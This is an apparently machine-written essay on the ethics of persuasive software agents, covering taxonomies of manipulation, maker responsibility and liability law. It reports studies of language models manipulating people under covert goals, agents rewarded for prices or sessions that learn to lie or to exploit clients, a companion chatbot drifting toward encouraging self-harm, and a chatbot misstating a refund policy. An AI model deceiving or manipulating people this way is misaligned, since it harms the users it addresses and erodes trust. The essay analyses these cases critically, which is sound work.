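# The ethics of persuasive software agents that have goals of their own

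## Persuasive software agents and what counts as their own intentions

A persuasive software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in order to change what someone else believes or does. An online shop may use one to haggle with customers, and a clinic may use one to talk a patient through depression or coach a smoker towards quitting. The recommendation programs on news and video sites are related but simpler. A program's maker is the people or company that design, train or deploy it. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and a counterparty is anyone it deals with but does not represent. In the shop, the seller is the principal and the customer is the counterparty. The roles are less clear in the clinic, where the program speaks as the patient's helper while the company behind it may earn money from every conversation. Most of the ethical trouble arises because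 the program has a goal that need not match that of the person it addresses.

### What makes a program an agent

Computer scientists spent much of the 1990s arguing over the word "agent". Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed some ten definitions before offering their own. Under their definition, an agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in ways that affect what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because it stops after producing its output, which normally doesn't affect what it reads next time. A spell checker run over a finished document doesn't qualify either, though one that corrects text during typing might. A thermostat does qualify, and Franklin and Graesser accept this result for the sake of having a definition.

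Franklin and Graesser use the phrase "its own agenda" in a weak sense. A software agent's goals are "designed in by some other agent", usually a programmer. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) require somewhat more in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*. Their agent has a model of its environment, uses the model to choose actions that serve its goals, and revises the model based on what happens. An ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify, because it has no model to revise. When the environment includes a person, the model is partly a model of that person.

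A persuasive agent differs from an advertisement because it receives feedback from the people it tries to persuade. A poster is also meant to persuade, but it shows everyone the same picture and registers nothing about who walked past. An agent picks a video, a price or a sentence, and the person's response provides information about that person and determines how successful the choice was. The agent then chooses again. A banner on a web page is not an agent either, but the program that selects it is. That program weighs what each advertiser will pay against the estimated chance that this visitor will click.

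Conversation with a software agent can persuade people more than a written message does, but not always. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults either discuss a political issue with a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text) or read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Conversation moved opinions 41% more than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, compared chats with Google's Gemini 3 Pro against one-sided information cards, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. On public policy and on investing, chat outperformed the cards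 on three of four measures. On health supplements the results were mixed, and in one condition people who chatted were less likely than card readers to strengthen their initial preference.

Adapting to a person during a conversation is also different from already having personal information about them. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model personal information increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study by Salvi and others with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading than a human without it. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it cannot isolate the effect of the information. The 0.43-point figure is a better guide to that effect, at least for political opinions.

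El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, add two worries that have little to do with personal data. An agent can influence someone over a long exchange in steps too small to notice, and humans review at most a small fraction of the conversations.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion, nudging, manipulation

The psychologist BJ Fogg, who founded the study of persuasive computers, defined persuasion in *Persuasive Computers* (1998) as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts". This definition is broad enough to include lies and threats. Later authors disagree about what persuasion covers. El-Sayed and colleagues include both rational persuasion, which works through facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, of which deception is a special case. Burr and colleagues use the word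 only for influence without deception or coercion. A sales agent that lies is therefore persuading in El-Sayed's sense but not in Burr's. The broad sense is more useful for ethics, because calling something persuasion then leaves open whether it was acceptable.

Deception means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief, and lying is one way to do it. A hotel-booking agent lies if it reports that two rooms are left when forty are free. If it accurately reports that two rooms are left *at this rate* but doesn't mention the other thirty-eight, which cost one euro more, it may cause the same false belief without stating anything false.

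Coercion removes options or attaches penalties to them, but accounts differ on how much pressure it takes. El-Sayed and colleagues have in mind "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of bodily harm. Burr and colleagues require much less, and count a promotional video that the viewer cannot skip, or a service that demands personal data before granting access, as mild coercion. Taken literally, their version could make every price coercive, since a shop that asks for money also imposes a condition. Whether a condition is coercive probably depends on whether the person had a claim to the option without it. Burr and colleagues do not settle that, though they concede that such cases can be hard to classify.

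Nudging steers a choice through predictable habits of thought. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as working "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives", and they require it to be easy and cheap to avoid. The booking agent nudges when it ticks the breakfast box in advance. A fitness tracker also nudges when it reminds its wearer of a bedtime the wearer chose earlier, and few people would object to that.

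Manipulation, the most contested of these terms, is influence that bypasses a person's judgement. Many philosophers hold that it has to be hidden, but Michael Klenk has argued that there are counterexamples. A companion program that tells a user how hurt it will be if he logs off would be one, since it applies its pressure openly. Disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with a machine, that it is trying to persuade them, how it is doing so, or for whom. It would do little about that kind of pressure.

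Whether manipulation has to be intended is equally unsettled. El-Sayed and colleagues define a manipulative output by what it exploits and its likely effect on someone's decision-making, without mentioning anyone's purpose. Two years later Akbulut and colleagues, an overlapping team at Google DeepMind, wrote of "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. Applying that wording to a program requires identifying who or what acted deliberately.

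### An intention as a stored plan

One tradition in computer science attributes intentions to the program itself, in a limited but exact sense. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains the belief-desire-intention design through a system for managing air traffic at Sydney airport. In this design, beliefs, desires and intentions are parts of the program's stored state. Beliefs are its information about the world, such as wind readings, which may be out of date. Desires are its objectives and their priorities, which can conflict. For example, landing one aircraft at exactly 19:00 may be incompatible with maximizing use of the runway.

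Rao and Georgeff also give the program intentions. An intention is the currently chosen course of action, which the program stores and reconsiders only when something significant changes. The program would use up time it needed for directing aircraft if it recalculated the best course of action at every gust of wind, but if it always ran its chosen plan to the end, it would sooner or later carry out one that the wind had made useless. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who, according to Rao and Georgeff's earlier *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), treats intentions as partial plans that an agent has committed itself to carrying out.

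Agents differ in how firmly they commit to their plans. Suppose a bargaining agent plans to hold at 780 euros for three rounds and then come down by 20, and the buyer mentions having just lost a job. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief that conflicts with its plan, so it holds its price. A single-minded agent accepts the news, lowers its estimate of what the buyer can pay, and may drop the plan. An open-minded agent also allows its desires to change, so it could drop the plan because the seller has decided that a quick sale matters more than a good price. The choice of commitment rule matters morally for a persuasive agent because it determines whether anything the other person says can stop it.

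Liu, Helfenstein and Wahlstedt (2008), in *Social Psychology of Persuasion Applied to Human–Agent Interaction*, built a persuasive agent on this design. They added a component to its intentions that argued for whatever the agent had decided to recommend, while the user made the final decision. In their first experiment, three groups of ten people had to accept or reject 72 file updates, which arrived every ten seconds. One group worked alone, one with a plain agent, and one with a persuasive agent that appeared as a female figure named Elina. During the middle third of the task, the researchers made the agents' support unreliable, including misleading suggestions. People with the persuasive agent performed better overall, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to a more trusting relationship and not to the quality of the advice alone. The groups were small, but a less scrupulous maker could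 exploit trust that does not depend on good advice. In a second experiment, influence that was too conspicuous made users uncomfortable and resistant.

When a program stores its plans in a data structure, anyone who wants to know what it intended can read the plan there. Whether a stored plan is the kind of intention that could make an act manipulative is a separate dispute. Most language-model agents are not designed to store plans this way, so we need a different explanation of where their persuasive purpose comes from.

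### Inherited intent, and goals that nobody wrote down

Fogg's answer was that the purpose is always borrowed. Persuasion requires intent, and he held that machines have none. A rainstorm sells umbrellas without persuading anybody. A computer, on his view, counts as persuasive only when it inherits an intent from human beings, and he named three sources:

- Endogenous intent comes from the maker. Fogg's example is a video game whose designers meant it to teach children good health habits.
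- Exogenous intent comes from whoever supplies the device to someone else, like a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become organised.
- Autogenous intent comes from the user, such as a person who buys a calorie counter to change their own eating.

Fogg admitted that the categories overlap. A calorie counter that a doctor gives to a willing patient could get its intent from all three sources at once. Cases are harder when nobody had thought of the persuasive aim, or the means to it, before the program started running.

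Burr and colleagues describe how a program can come to behave in ways nobody intended. The designer chooses a fixed utility function, which measures the program's success. The program can learn its model of the world, and in doing so may find a shortcut that works extremely well by that measure. For example, a news recommender whose success is measured in clicks might learn that one anxious reader clicks on frightening headlines late at night. The designer intended to get clicks and the reader intended to follow the news, but nobody intended the reader to be frightened.

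This is still endogenous intent in the sense that the maker set out to change behaviour. But the maker intended only the end and left the means open, and people often object to the means. The reader's own intent is no better a guide. Burr and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which a program learned from the BBC's most-clicked stories what its audience found appealing, then ranked 33 news outlets by that standard. Several tabloids ranked above the BBC. Burr and colleagues take this to suggest that such systems may be learning what people cannot resist rather than what they came for.

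Today's language-model agents acquire their goals in stages. Initial training on text lets a model write like many different persuaders but gives it no particular cause to promote. The developer then trains it further to favour some kinds of reply over others. The business that deploys the model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users generally do not see, and the user adds requests of their own. Fogg's scheme fits the goals described so far rather well, with developer, business and user as its three sources.

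It works less well for what training adds. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each model a stance by prompt, then tried to make the models more persuasive. Training them to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect. They had more success with a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's belief. At each turn the system produced at least twelve candidate replies and sent the one predicted to shift belief the most. This added 2.32 percentage points of persuasion for the open models they tested. Across their experiments, the methods that raised persuasiveness also lowered factual accuracy, although inaccuracy was not the target. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the choice of tactics part of training too. It found no single psychological strategy that worked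 best everywhere, so it used examples of preferred and rejected replies to train models to pick a strategy to suit the situation.

Akbulut and colleagues come closest to separating an agent's goal from the methods it uses to pursue it. In one condition, the system prompt gave Gemini a covert goal and told it which manipulative techniques to use. In the other, the prompt gave only the goal and an instruction not to deceive or invent misinformation. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies in the first condition contained at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or fear. In the second, 8.8% did, even though the prompt had not requested any manipulative techniques. That 8.8% may include replies that weren't manipulative, because a language model identified the cues and some appeals to fear are reasonable when a policy is frightening. On this topic, the two conditions did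 not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded.

### The agent whose reward depends on what someone else does

Burr and colleagues offer a model that works without settling whose intent is at play. An agent finds its environment in some state *sᵢ* and has a set of actions *A* to choose from. Each action *a* might lead to various new states *sⱼ*. The agent has an estimate of how likely each one is, *P*, and a number for how good each one would be, *U*. The expected utility of an action is the sum of these values, each weighted by its probability:

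$$EU(a, s_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} P(s_j \mid a, s_i)\, U(a, s_j)$$

The agent picks the action with the highest total. *P* represents its beliefs and *U* its goals. Real agents, human or artificial, rarely compute the whole sum. They rely on shortcuts instead, so an outsider who knows the shortcuts can steer them.

The relevant case is one where the new state includes something a person does. Suppose a news agent receives a reward of 1 per click and can show one of two headlines (the numbers are invented). The sober headline has a 10% chance of a click and the misleading one has a 25% chance, so their expected utilities are 0.10 and 0.25, and the agent shows the misleading one. Now suppose the sober article is worth 4 to a reader who opens it and the misleading article is worth −1. The reader's expected benefit is 0.40 from the sober headline and −0.25 from the misleading one, but the agent's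 calculation doesn't include this benefit. The agent can therefore make the worse choice for the reader without ill will, or any attitude toward the reader at all.

The same formula can describe the user, so Burr and colleagues classify an agent's influence by which part of the user's decision it affects.

| Kind of influence | What happens to the user's decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Actions disappear from *A*, or conditions attach to them | A video the user cannot skip |
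| Deception | The user misjudges what an option will bring | Clickbait |
| Trading | New or better options raise the utility of both sides | A discount, or a recommendation the user is glad of |
| Nudging | Biases and habits tip the choice; the payoffs stay roughly the same | A default setting |
| Lasting change of beliefs | The user's *P* shifts | A narrowing diet of political news |
| Lasting change of desires | The user's *U* shifts | Compulsive use of an app |

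A trading agent estimates what the user values so that it can make offers the user will accept. This is easy to mistake for benevolence, but the user's gain is a means to the agent's own reward. The difference may not matter much as long as the gain and the reward rise together. The agent may also cause lasting changes in the user without aiming at them. For example, a reader clicks on a partisan article, the agent offers more of the same, the reader's views harden, and the next round of clicks confirms the agent's model. Burr and colleagues present this as a possibility that needs study, and they say the evidence on addiction to social media was too limited to settle the matter.

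The taxonomy is weakest in its treatment of nudging. Burr and colleagues accept that a nudge can work against the user's interests, through emotional associations or social pressure, but still classify it as persuasion because it misrepresents nothing. El-Sayed and colleagues would call many of the same acts manipulation, so calling an act a nudge does little to settle whether it is manipulative.

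### Opponents and partners

Burr and colleagues call the interaction cooperative if the agent's utility function matches the user's, and competitive to the extent that it doesn't. An agent is an opponent if its goal is at least partly served by what is worse for the person it persuades. It is a partner if it is presented to that person as sharing their goal. A single agent can be both, because the first term concerns payoffs and the second concerns presentation.

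In the first, an agent sells a second-hand bicycle for its owner. The owner's reservation price, the lowest she will accept, is 600 euros. The buyer's, the highest he will pay, is 800. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 600 and the buyer gains 800 − *p*. Any price between 600 and 800 leaves both better off than no sale, but the gains always add up to 200, so each extra euro for the seller is a euro less for the buyer. At 700 they gain 100 each, while at 780 the seller gains 180 and the buyer 20.

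The agent does not know the figure of 800. If it treats every reservation price from 600 to 900 as equally likely and can make one final offer, it puts the chance that the buyer accepts a price *p* at (900 − *p*)/300. The expected gain is then (*p* − 600)(900 − *p*)/300, which is highest at 750. The buyer accepts that price and comes out 50 euros ahead. If the agent instead invents a rival bidder and the buyer pays 790, he is still 10 euros better off than if he had walked away, but 40 worse off than without the lie. Offering free delivery that costs the seller 10 and is worth 30 to the buyer is trading, because it raises the total to be shared from 200 to 220. It is harder to judge an agent that talks the buyer into valuing the bicycle at 900 and then charges 850. He has lost 50 euros by his old valuation but gained 50 by his new one. Which valuation should count depends a good deal on whether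 he learned something true about the bicycle.

The second case is a therapy agent that receives a reward of 2*n* when a client has *n* sessions in a week, perhaps because its maker charges by the session. The client's benefit is 10*n* − *n*². The first sessions help a great deal, later ones help less, and eventually they crowd out the rest of the client's life.

| Sessions a week | Agent's reward, 2*n* | Client's benefit, 10*n* − *n*² |
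|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 |

The two interests agree up to the fifth session, so an agent that coaxes a reluctant client into a fourth is doing the client good. The sixth session adds 2 to the agent's reward and takes 1 from the client's benefit; the seventh adds another 2 and takes away 3. By the tenth, the client's benefit is gone. Nothing in the agent's reward marks the turning point, and the agent's manner need not change there. The bicycle buyer can discount what he hears because he knows he is dealing with the other side, but the therapy client has come to a partner that, from the sixth session on, is also an opponent. Asking the client may not reveal the change either, because a week of daily sessions can alter how much someone wants the next one.

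## The view that makers answer for what their agents persuade people to do

Someone should be held responsible when a sales agent invents a rival bidder or a therapy agent coaxes a client into a tenth weekly session. In *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999) argued that the program itself can never be responsible. They define persuasion as an intentional effort to change attitudes or behaviour, and no computer of their day had been shown to form its own intentions or make its own choices, so it was not a free moral agent. Their example is a slot machine with a gripping story that entices people to gamble away their savings. The machine deserves neither blame for this nor credit for the fun. Its creators and the casino that bought it answer for its motivations, methods and outcomes, and they share responsibility with the gamblers for the choice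 to gamble.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander follow the ethicist Kenneth Andersen, who held that everyone involved in an act of persuasion is fully accountable for the outcome. If Brian talks Fannie into murdering Jeff, both are fully responsible for the murder. On this view, a maker is responsible for what its software persuades a customer to do, even though the customer made the final decision. Hired programmers are responsible too, and Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander hold them more accountable than an artist who paints a billboard, because a program keeps responding to the people it persuades.

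The view is strongest as a rule that makers cannot excuse themselves by blaming the program. Blaming it would change nothing, since it owns nothing to pay damages with and the company could go on selling it. The maker can change the program's design, test it or withdraw it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise argues that an agent cannot owe anything in law, so its duties have to pass to someone else, such as the company that deploys it. This also applies to programs that store plans, and so have intentions in Rao and Georgeff's limited sense, because storing a plan does not make a program able to owe a customer a refund.

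### Motivations, methods and outcomes

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander judge an act of persuasion by its motivations, methods and outcomes. They distinguish intent from motivation, the reason for having that intent, with an example about diet. Three people all intend to persuade a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables. One wants the stranger to live better, another wants to raise the income of the family farm, and the third hopes the stranger will eat something rotten and fall ill. These differences in motivation matter morally. They call the first person laudable and place the farmer in a more neutral zone, where the judgment depends more on culture, methods and outcomes. Most commercial agents belong in the same zone as the farmer.

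Persuasion by a program is more complicated, because the motivation is the designer's, while the technology has the persuasive intent built into it and carries out the methods. Methods can be wrong even when the motivation is good, as when someone sells fruit by exaggerating the dangers of not eating it.

For outcomes, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander give a flow chart that amounts to this:

| Outcome | If it is ethical | If it is unethical |
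|---|---|---|
| Intended | The designer deserves praise | The designer is at fault |
| Unintended but reasonably predictable | The designer gets no credit | The designer is at fault |
| Unintended and not reasonably predictable | The designer is not responsible | The designer is not responsible |

The middle row deliberately assigns makers full blame for bad side effects they could have predicted but didn't aim at, and no praise for good ones. The persuader is not responsible if the stranger dies of a rare allergy to kumquats, but would be if the allergy were common. Most of this view's difficulties come from the bottom right-hand cell.

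### The eight principles

From this scheme Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander draw eight principles for makers:

1. The intended outcome must be one that would be ethical if a person had done the persuading, or if it had come about without any persuasion.
2. The motivation must be one that would be acceptable behind ordinary human persuasion.
3. Makers must consider, deal with and take responsibility for every reasonably predictable outcome.
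4. The technology must respect users' privacy at least as much as its makers respect their own.
5. Technology that passes personal information to a third party needs close scrutiny.
6. Makers should disclose their motivations, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
7. The technology must not misinform people in order to persuade them.
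8. Makers should never seek to persuade people of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. This is the golden rule of persuasion.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander defend most of their principles as rules that do more good than harm when people always follow them, even though the principles look like absolute prohibitions. They also suggest reading the principles as risk factors, so the more of them a design violates, the more likely it is to be unethical.

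Under the first two principles, the maker imagines a human doing the persuading and asks whether that would be acceptable by ordinary ethical standards. This test works well for a single conversation but less well for a program that holds a million of them. A shop assistant who flatters a customer does little harm, but a program can learn from every previous customer which flattery sells, which no assistant could do. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander do call for heightened scrutiny where persuasion would be impractical without technology, though they had in mind things like a pulse monitor for exercise.

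On privacy, they compare two bathroom sinks. One scolds a child for leaving the water running but doesn't share the information with anyone else, which makes it the kind of device they call a "little sister". The other, a "big brother", records whether restaurant staff wash their hands and reports them to their employer. They consider little sisters less likely to violate privacy. A therapy agent can seem like a little sister even though its transcripts go to the company that runs it.

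The disclosure principle has an exception because people who know they are being persuaded may resist, even when the persuasion is good for them. But the maker decides both whether the goal is ethical and whether disclosure would undermine it. A company that sincerely believes in its food supplement could conclude that it meets both conditions and need not disclose.

The accuracy principle has no such exception. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine a bathroom scale that tells a teenage girl she weighs less than she does, to lower her risk of an eating disorder. They reject it despite its good motive, because she might find out and then distrust every persuasive device. People expect car salesmen to bend the truth and watch for it, but they have no instinct for spotting a lie from a machine. So a maker with a good enough goal may keep quiet about its methods but may not have the agent state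 a falsehood. It is unclear whether the principle also forbids the hotel agent's true but misleading statement about the rooms left. It does if misinforming means causing a false belief, but not if it means stating something false.

### Testing the golden rule

The golden rule depends only on what the maker himself would consent to be persuaded of. A maker of betting apps who loves to gamble, and would happily let an app talk him into a wager, passes it even though many of his customers have less money than he does or find it harder to stop. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander notice the same weakness in their privacy principle, since a designer who cares little for his own privacy might not respect other people's enough.

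The golden rule can also condemn the wrong person. In their own example, a father who smokes a pack a day designs a program to get his teenage son to quit, though he would not consent to such persuasion himself. They reply that a design that breaks one principle needs a closer look but is not necessarily unethical. They also expect the other principles to catch what the golden rule misses. For the betting app, they would have to fall back on whether it is ethical for a person to talk someone into a bet, which is disputed and, they admit, can vary with culture.

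Their defence of the golden rule is better than the rule itself. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed choosing ethical rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's place in society. Behind the veil, the betting enthusiast might turn out to be the customer who cannot stop, so his own taste for gambling no longer determines whether the persuasion is acceptable. But this test differs from the eighth principle, which relies on the maker's actual preferences. It is also harder to apply, because the maker has to know what the persuasion is like for the people being persuaded.

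Designers can ask the people a technology will affect what matters to them. Davis (2009), in *Design methods for ethical persuasive computing*, recommended two existing methods for doing this. In value sensitive design, designers work out whom a technology will affect, including people who never use it, and which of their values are at stake. In participatory design, future users help to design the technology. Davis tried the participatory method in a college "EcoHouse" and concluded in *Early experiences with participation in persuasive technology design* (2012) that designers should begin with participants who want to change, attend to power relations, and be open to building no technology at all.

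*A Set of Critical Heuristics for Value Sensitive Designers and Users* (Yetim, 2011) supplies questions for such discussions, grouped under three kinds of practical discussion that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished: pragmatic, ethical and moral. For a reminder from the betting app, a pragmatic question would be whether it brings players back, an ethical one whether coming back is good for them, and a moral one whether it is right towards everyone affected, including a player's family. The enthusiastic maker could answer the pragmatic question by himself, but he would need other people to answer the other two. *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, also by Yetim, adds a method for challenging where designers draw the boundary of a discussion.

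These fixes work better when the agent and the user share a goal than when their goals conflict. A smoker who wants to quit can help design the agent that will nag him, but a shop's customers don't want to pay more, and no workshop will get them to agree to it. Asking people is also unreliable once the agent has changed what they want, since a compulsive gambler may vote for more reminders to gamble. Consultation also takes time, and Knowles and Davis (2017), in *Is sustainability a special case for persuasion?*, warn that on a problem like climate change these methods can leave designers in "analysis paralysis".

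### The responsibility gap

Even a maker who consults everyone can only discuss what the agent is expected to do. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for machines that learn, this is not enough to make anyone responsible. He assumes that responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

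A learning machine has no such fixed list. Matthias describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. The failure was not a defect in the usual sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and its creator must permit them. Matthias thinks it does not help to know that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, because a statistic does not establish who is responsible for a particular failure. Society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that for some harms nobody is justly responsible.

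The argument largely carries over to persuasion, except that the errors now affect what people believe and want. The news recommender that learned to frighten an anxious reader late at night is an example. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's scheme also creates the gap. They clear the program of blame because it has no intentions, and they clear the designer of any bad outcome that was neither intended nor reasonably predictable, which can leave only the person who was persuaded to hold responsible.

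### Testing, strict liability and the decision to deploy

A maker's responsibility depends largely on what it has to foresee. Nobody can predict which sentence an agent will use on which customer, but the general kind of failure may be predictable. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander already required "significant user testing", and the known failures now include the manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted and the loss of accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. A company that now trains an agent to persuade can hardly say that false claims were unforeseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a similar point about the people who use agents. Negligence law is hard to apply to them while an agent's decisions are hard to foresee, but it could become easier to apply as the dangers become common knowledge.

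Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care but doubts that it can divide fault among several parties. He proposes reading the interaction log to find the step at which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. In one of his cases, based on lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a companion program shifts its own conversational aims over a long exchange until it encourages a vulnerable user to harm himself, which no one told it to do. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons his duties for purposes of his own, which lawyers call a frolic. In his view, the user bears no liability, and the developer is strictly liable for building a system that could drift without checking back.

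Strict liability makes a party pay for harm even if it was not at fault, so it avoids the question of whether that party could have foreseen the harm. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes it as a legal work-around for cases where causation or foreseeability is hard to establish. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive imposes this kind of liability. Under the text from the Council of the European Union, software counts as a product, and a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer therefore cannot use Matthias's argument about learning as an excuse. A warning label is not enough either, since listing every conceivable side effect does not make a defective product safe. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026,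 according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

The directive leaves part of the gap open. Manufacturers escape liability if they prove that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. The directive also excludes "information", such as the content of media files, and a manufacturer might argue that an agent's sales talk falls into this category. Most importantly, it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of personal data, and not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) discusses this limit alongside JPMorgan's practice of making clients bear the losses caused by the bank's AI agent.

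The EU planned a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want such rules back, while centre-right members consider the existing AI Act sufficient.

Strict liability settles who pays, but Matthias asked who is justly responsible, and a company can pay without deserving blame. The better moral reply is that the maker chose to release a program that learns by experimenting on people. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might answer for selling its lifts without properly advertising the danger, but he calls this "a different point". For persuasive agents it seems close to the main point. He thought society could not do without learning machines, citing planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. An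 online shop, however, can sell bicycles without an agent that experiments on its customers, and would mostly lose revenue by giving it up. *Operational Agency* (2026) makes the legal version of this argument, that when a developer builds a high-risk system, the system's later infringements do not break the chain of liability, because they are the risk the developer created and failed to reduce.

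California has written part of this reply into law. Since January 2026, under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) identified no defendant who had won with that argument, but Air Canada had tried it. The airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which was false. Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The California law bars little beyond this argument. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so Matthias's lift manufacturer could argue that nobody could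 have foreseen the harm.

These replies still leave cases in which a careful maker tested the agent, watched it in use, and missed something nobody could have found. Perhaps no one is to blame in those cases. Matthias himself doesn't blame a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. The absence of blame is tolerable as long as the injured person doesn't bear the loss alone.

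### The shop and the clinic

On this view, the agent selling the bicycle may bargain hard. Wanting a good price puts the seller in the farmer's neutral zone, and most sellers would accept the same treatment as buyers. The agent may probably keep the 600-euro reservation price secret, since revealing it would defeat a legitimate goal. Inventing a rival bidder breaks the accuracy principle. The makers are at fault even if the agent learned that trick by itself, because anyone who rewards a program for higher prices can predict that it may discover lying. Recovering the buyer's 40 euros is harder, because the product liability directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) mentions that courts can make companies give up profits they gained unfairly at others' expense, under the doctrine of unjust enrichment, which might fit better.

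The view judges the makers of the therapy agent more harshly. They chose to reward it for every session, and they could have worked out in advance that at some point another session would help the company and hurt the client. They may not have foreseen what the agent would say to bring the client back, but they are answerable for the reward that led it to say it. They should also have disclosed that they earn money from each session. The exception for ethical goals does not cover them, because from the sixth session on, their secrecy no longer serves the client's recovery. Yao would have the agent check regularly that it is still serving the client's goals, but a client who has come to crave the sessions may say that it is. The directive can make the maker liable if the client suffers a medically recognised psychological injury, but not if he loses only his evenings and his money. The view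 also assigns part of the responsibility to the person persuaded, and it has no clear way of reducing that part for a client who came because he was depressed.

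## The view that agents should judge their own persuasive acts

A maker can forbid its agent from inventing rival bidders, but it cannot check every sentence before the customer reads it. Whether an appeal to guilt is acceptable may depend on what the customer has just written. Marco Guerini and Oliviero Stock, researchers in Trento, therefore wanted the agent to do some ethical reasoning itself. They presented a model of this reasoning in their paper *Toward Ethical Persuasive Agents* at CMNA, a workshop on computer models of argument, in 2005.

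*Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* (Stock, Guerini and Pianesi, 2016) made the case more fully. Persuasion involves two acts, the message and what it gets the other person to do. Ethicists of persuasive technology had mostly judged the second. But an agent that adapts to its listener can choose among several messages for the same end, and the right choice depends on the listener, whom the maker doesn't know in advance. For example, an emotional appeal to live more healthily might offend a doctor, who wouldn't object to an argument from new medical evidence.

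The two acts can also conflict. In one example from Stock and colleagues, a system's goal is to get someone to take polluting waste to a distant disposal site, but it has no convincing argument for the trip. It could lie about a fine, or it could argue honestly for the less good option of separating the waste, labelling it and leaving it in the building's basement. Stock and colleagues leave the choice open. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's accuracy principle would rule out the lie, but a system can follow that principle only if it can detect that its own message is a lie.

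*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for software in general. It uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics covers what law and safety rules require, and designers can settle it in advance. Soft ethics covers the choices that remain open within those limits, such as how to balance privacy against personalisation, on which people disagree and change their minds. The paper argues that systems should learn people's preferences about these choices while running, and negotiate between them. This is riskier for a persuasive agent than for the paper's example, an environmental monitoring drone, because the agent may be changing the preferences it should consult.

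### Ethical reasoning above the message planner

*Approaches to Verbal Persuasion in Intelligent User Interfaces* (Guerini, Stock and colleagues, 2011) describes a prototype called Promoter that plans persuasive messages in two layers. The lower layer is a catalogue of strategies taken from different theories of persuasion. Each strategy is a rule that becomes available only when certain social, emotional and cognitive conditions are met. The upper layer, a "meta-reasoning module", selects, orders and modifies strategies to build a complex message. Ethical reasoning could also take place in this upper layer, though the paper lists it as a future challenge.

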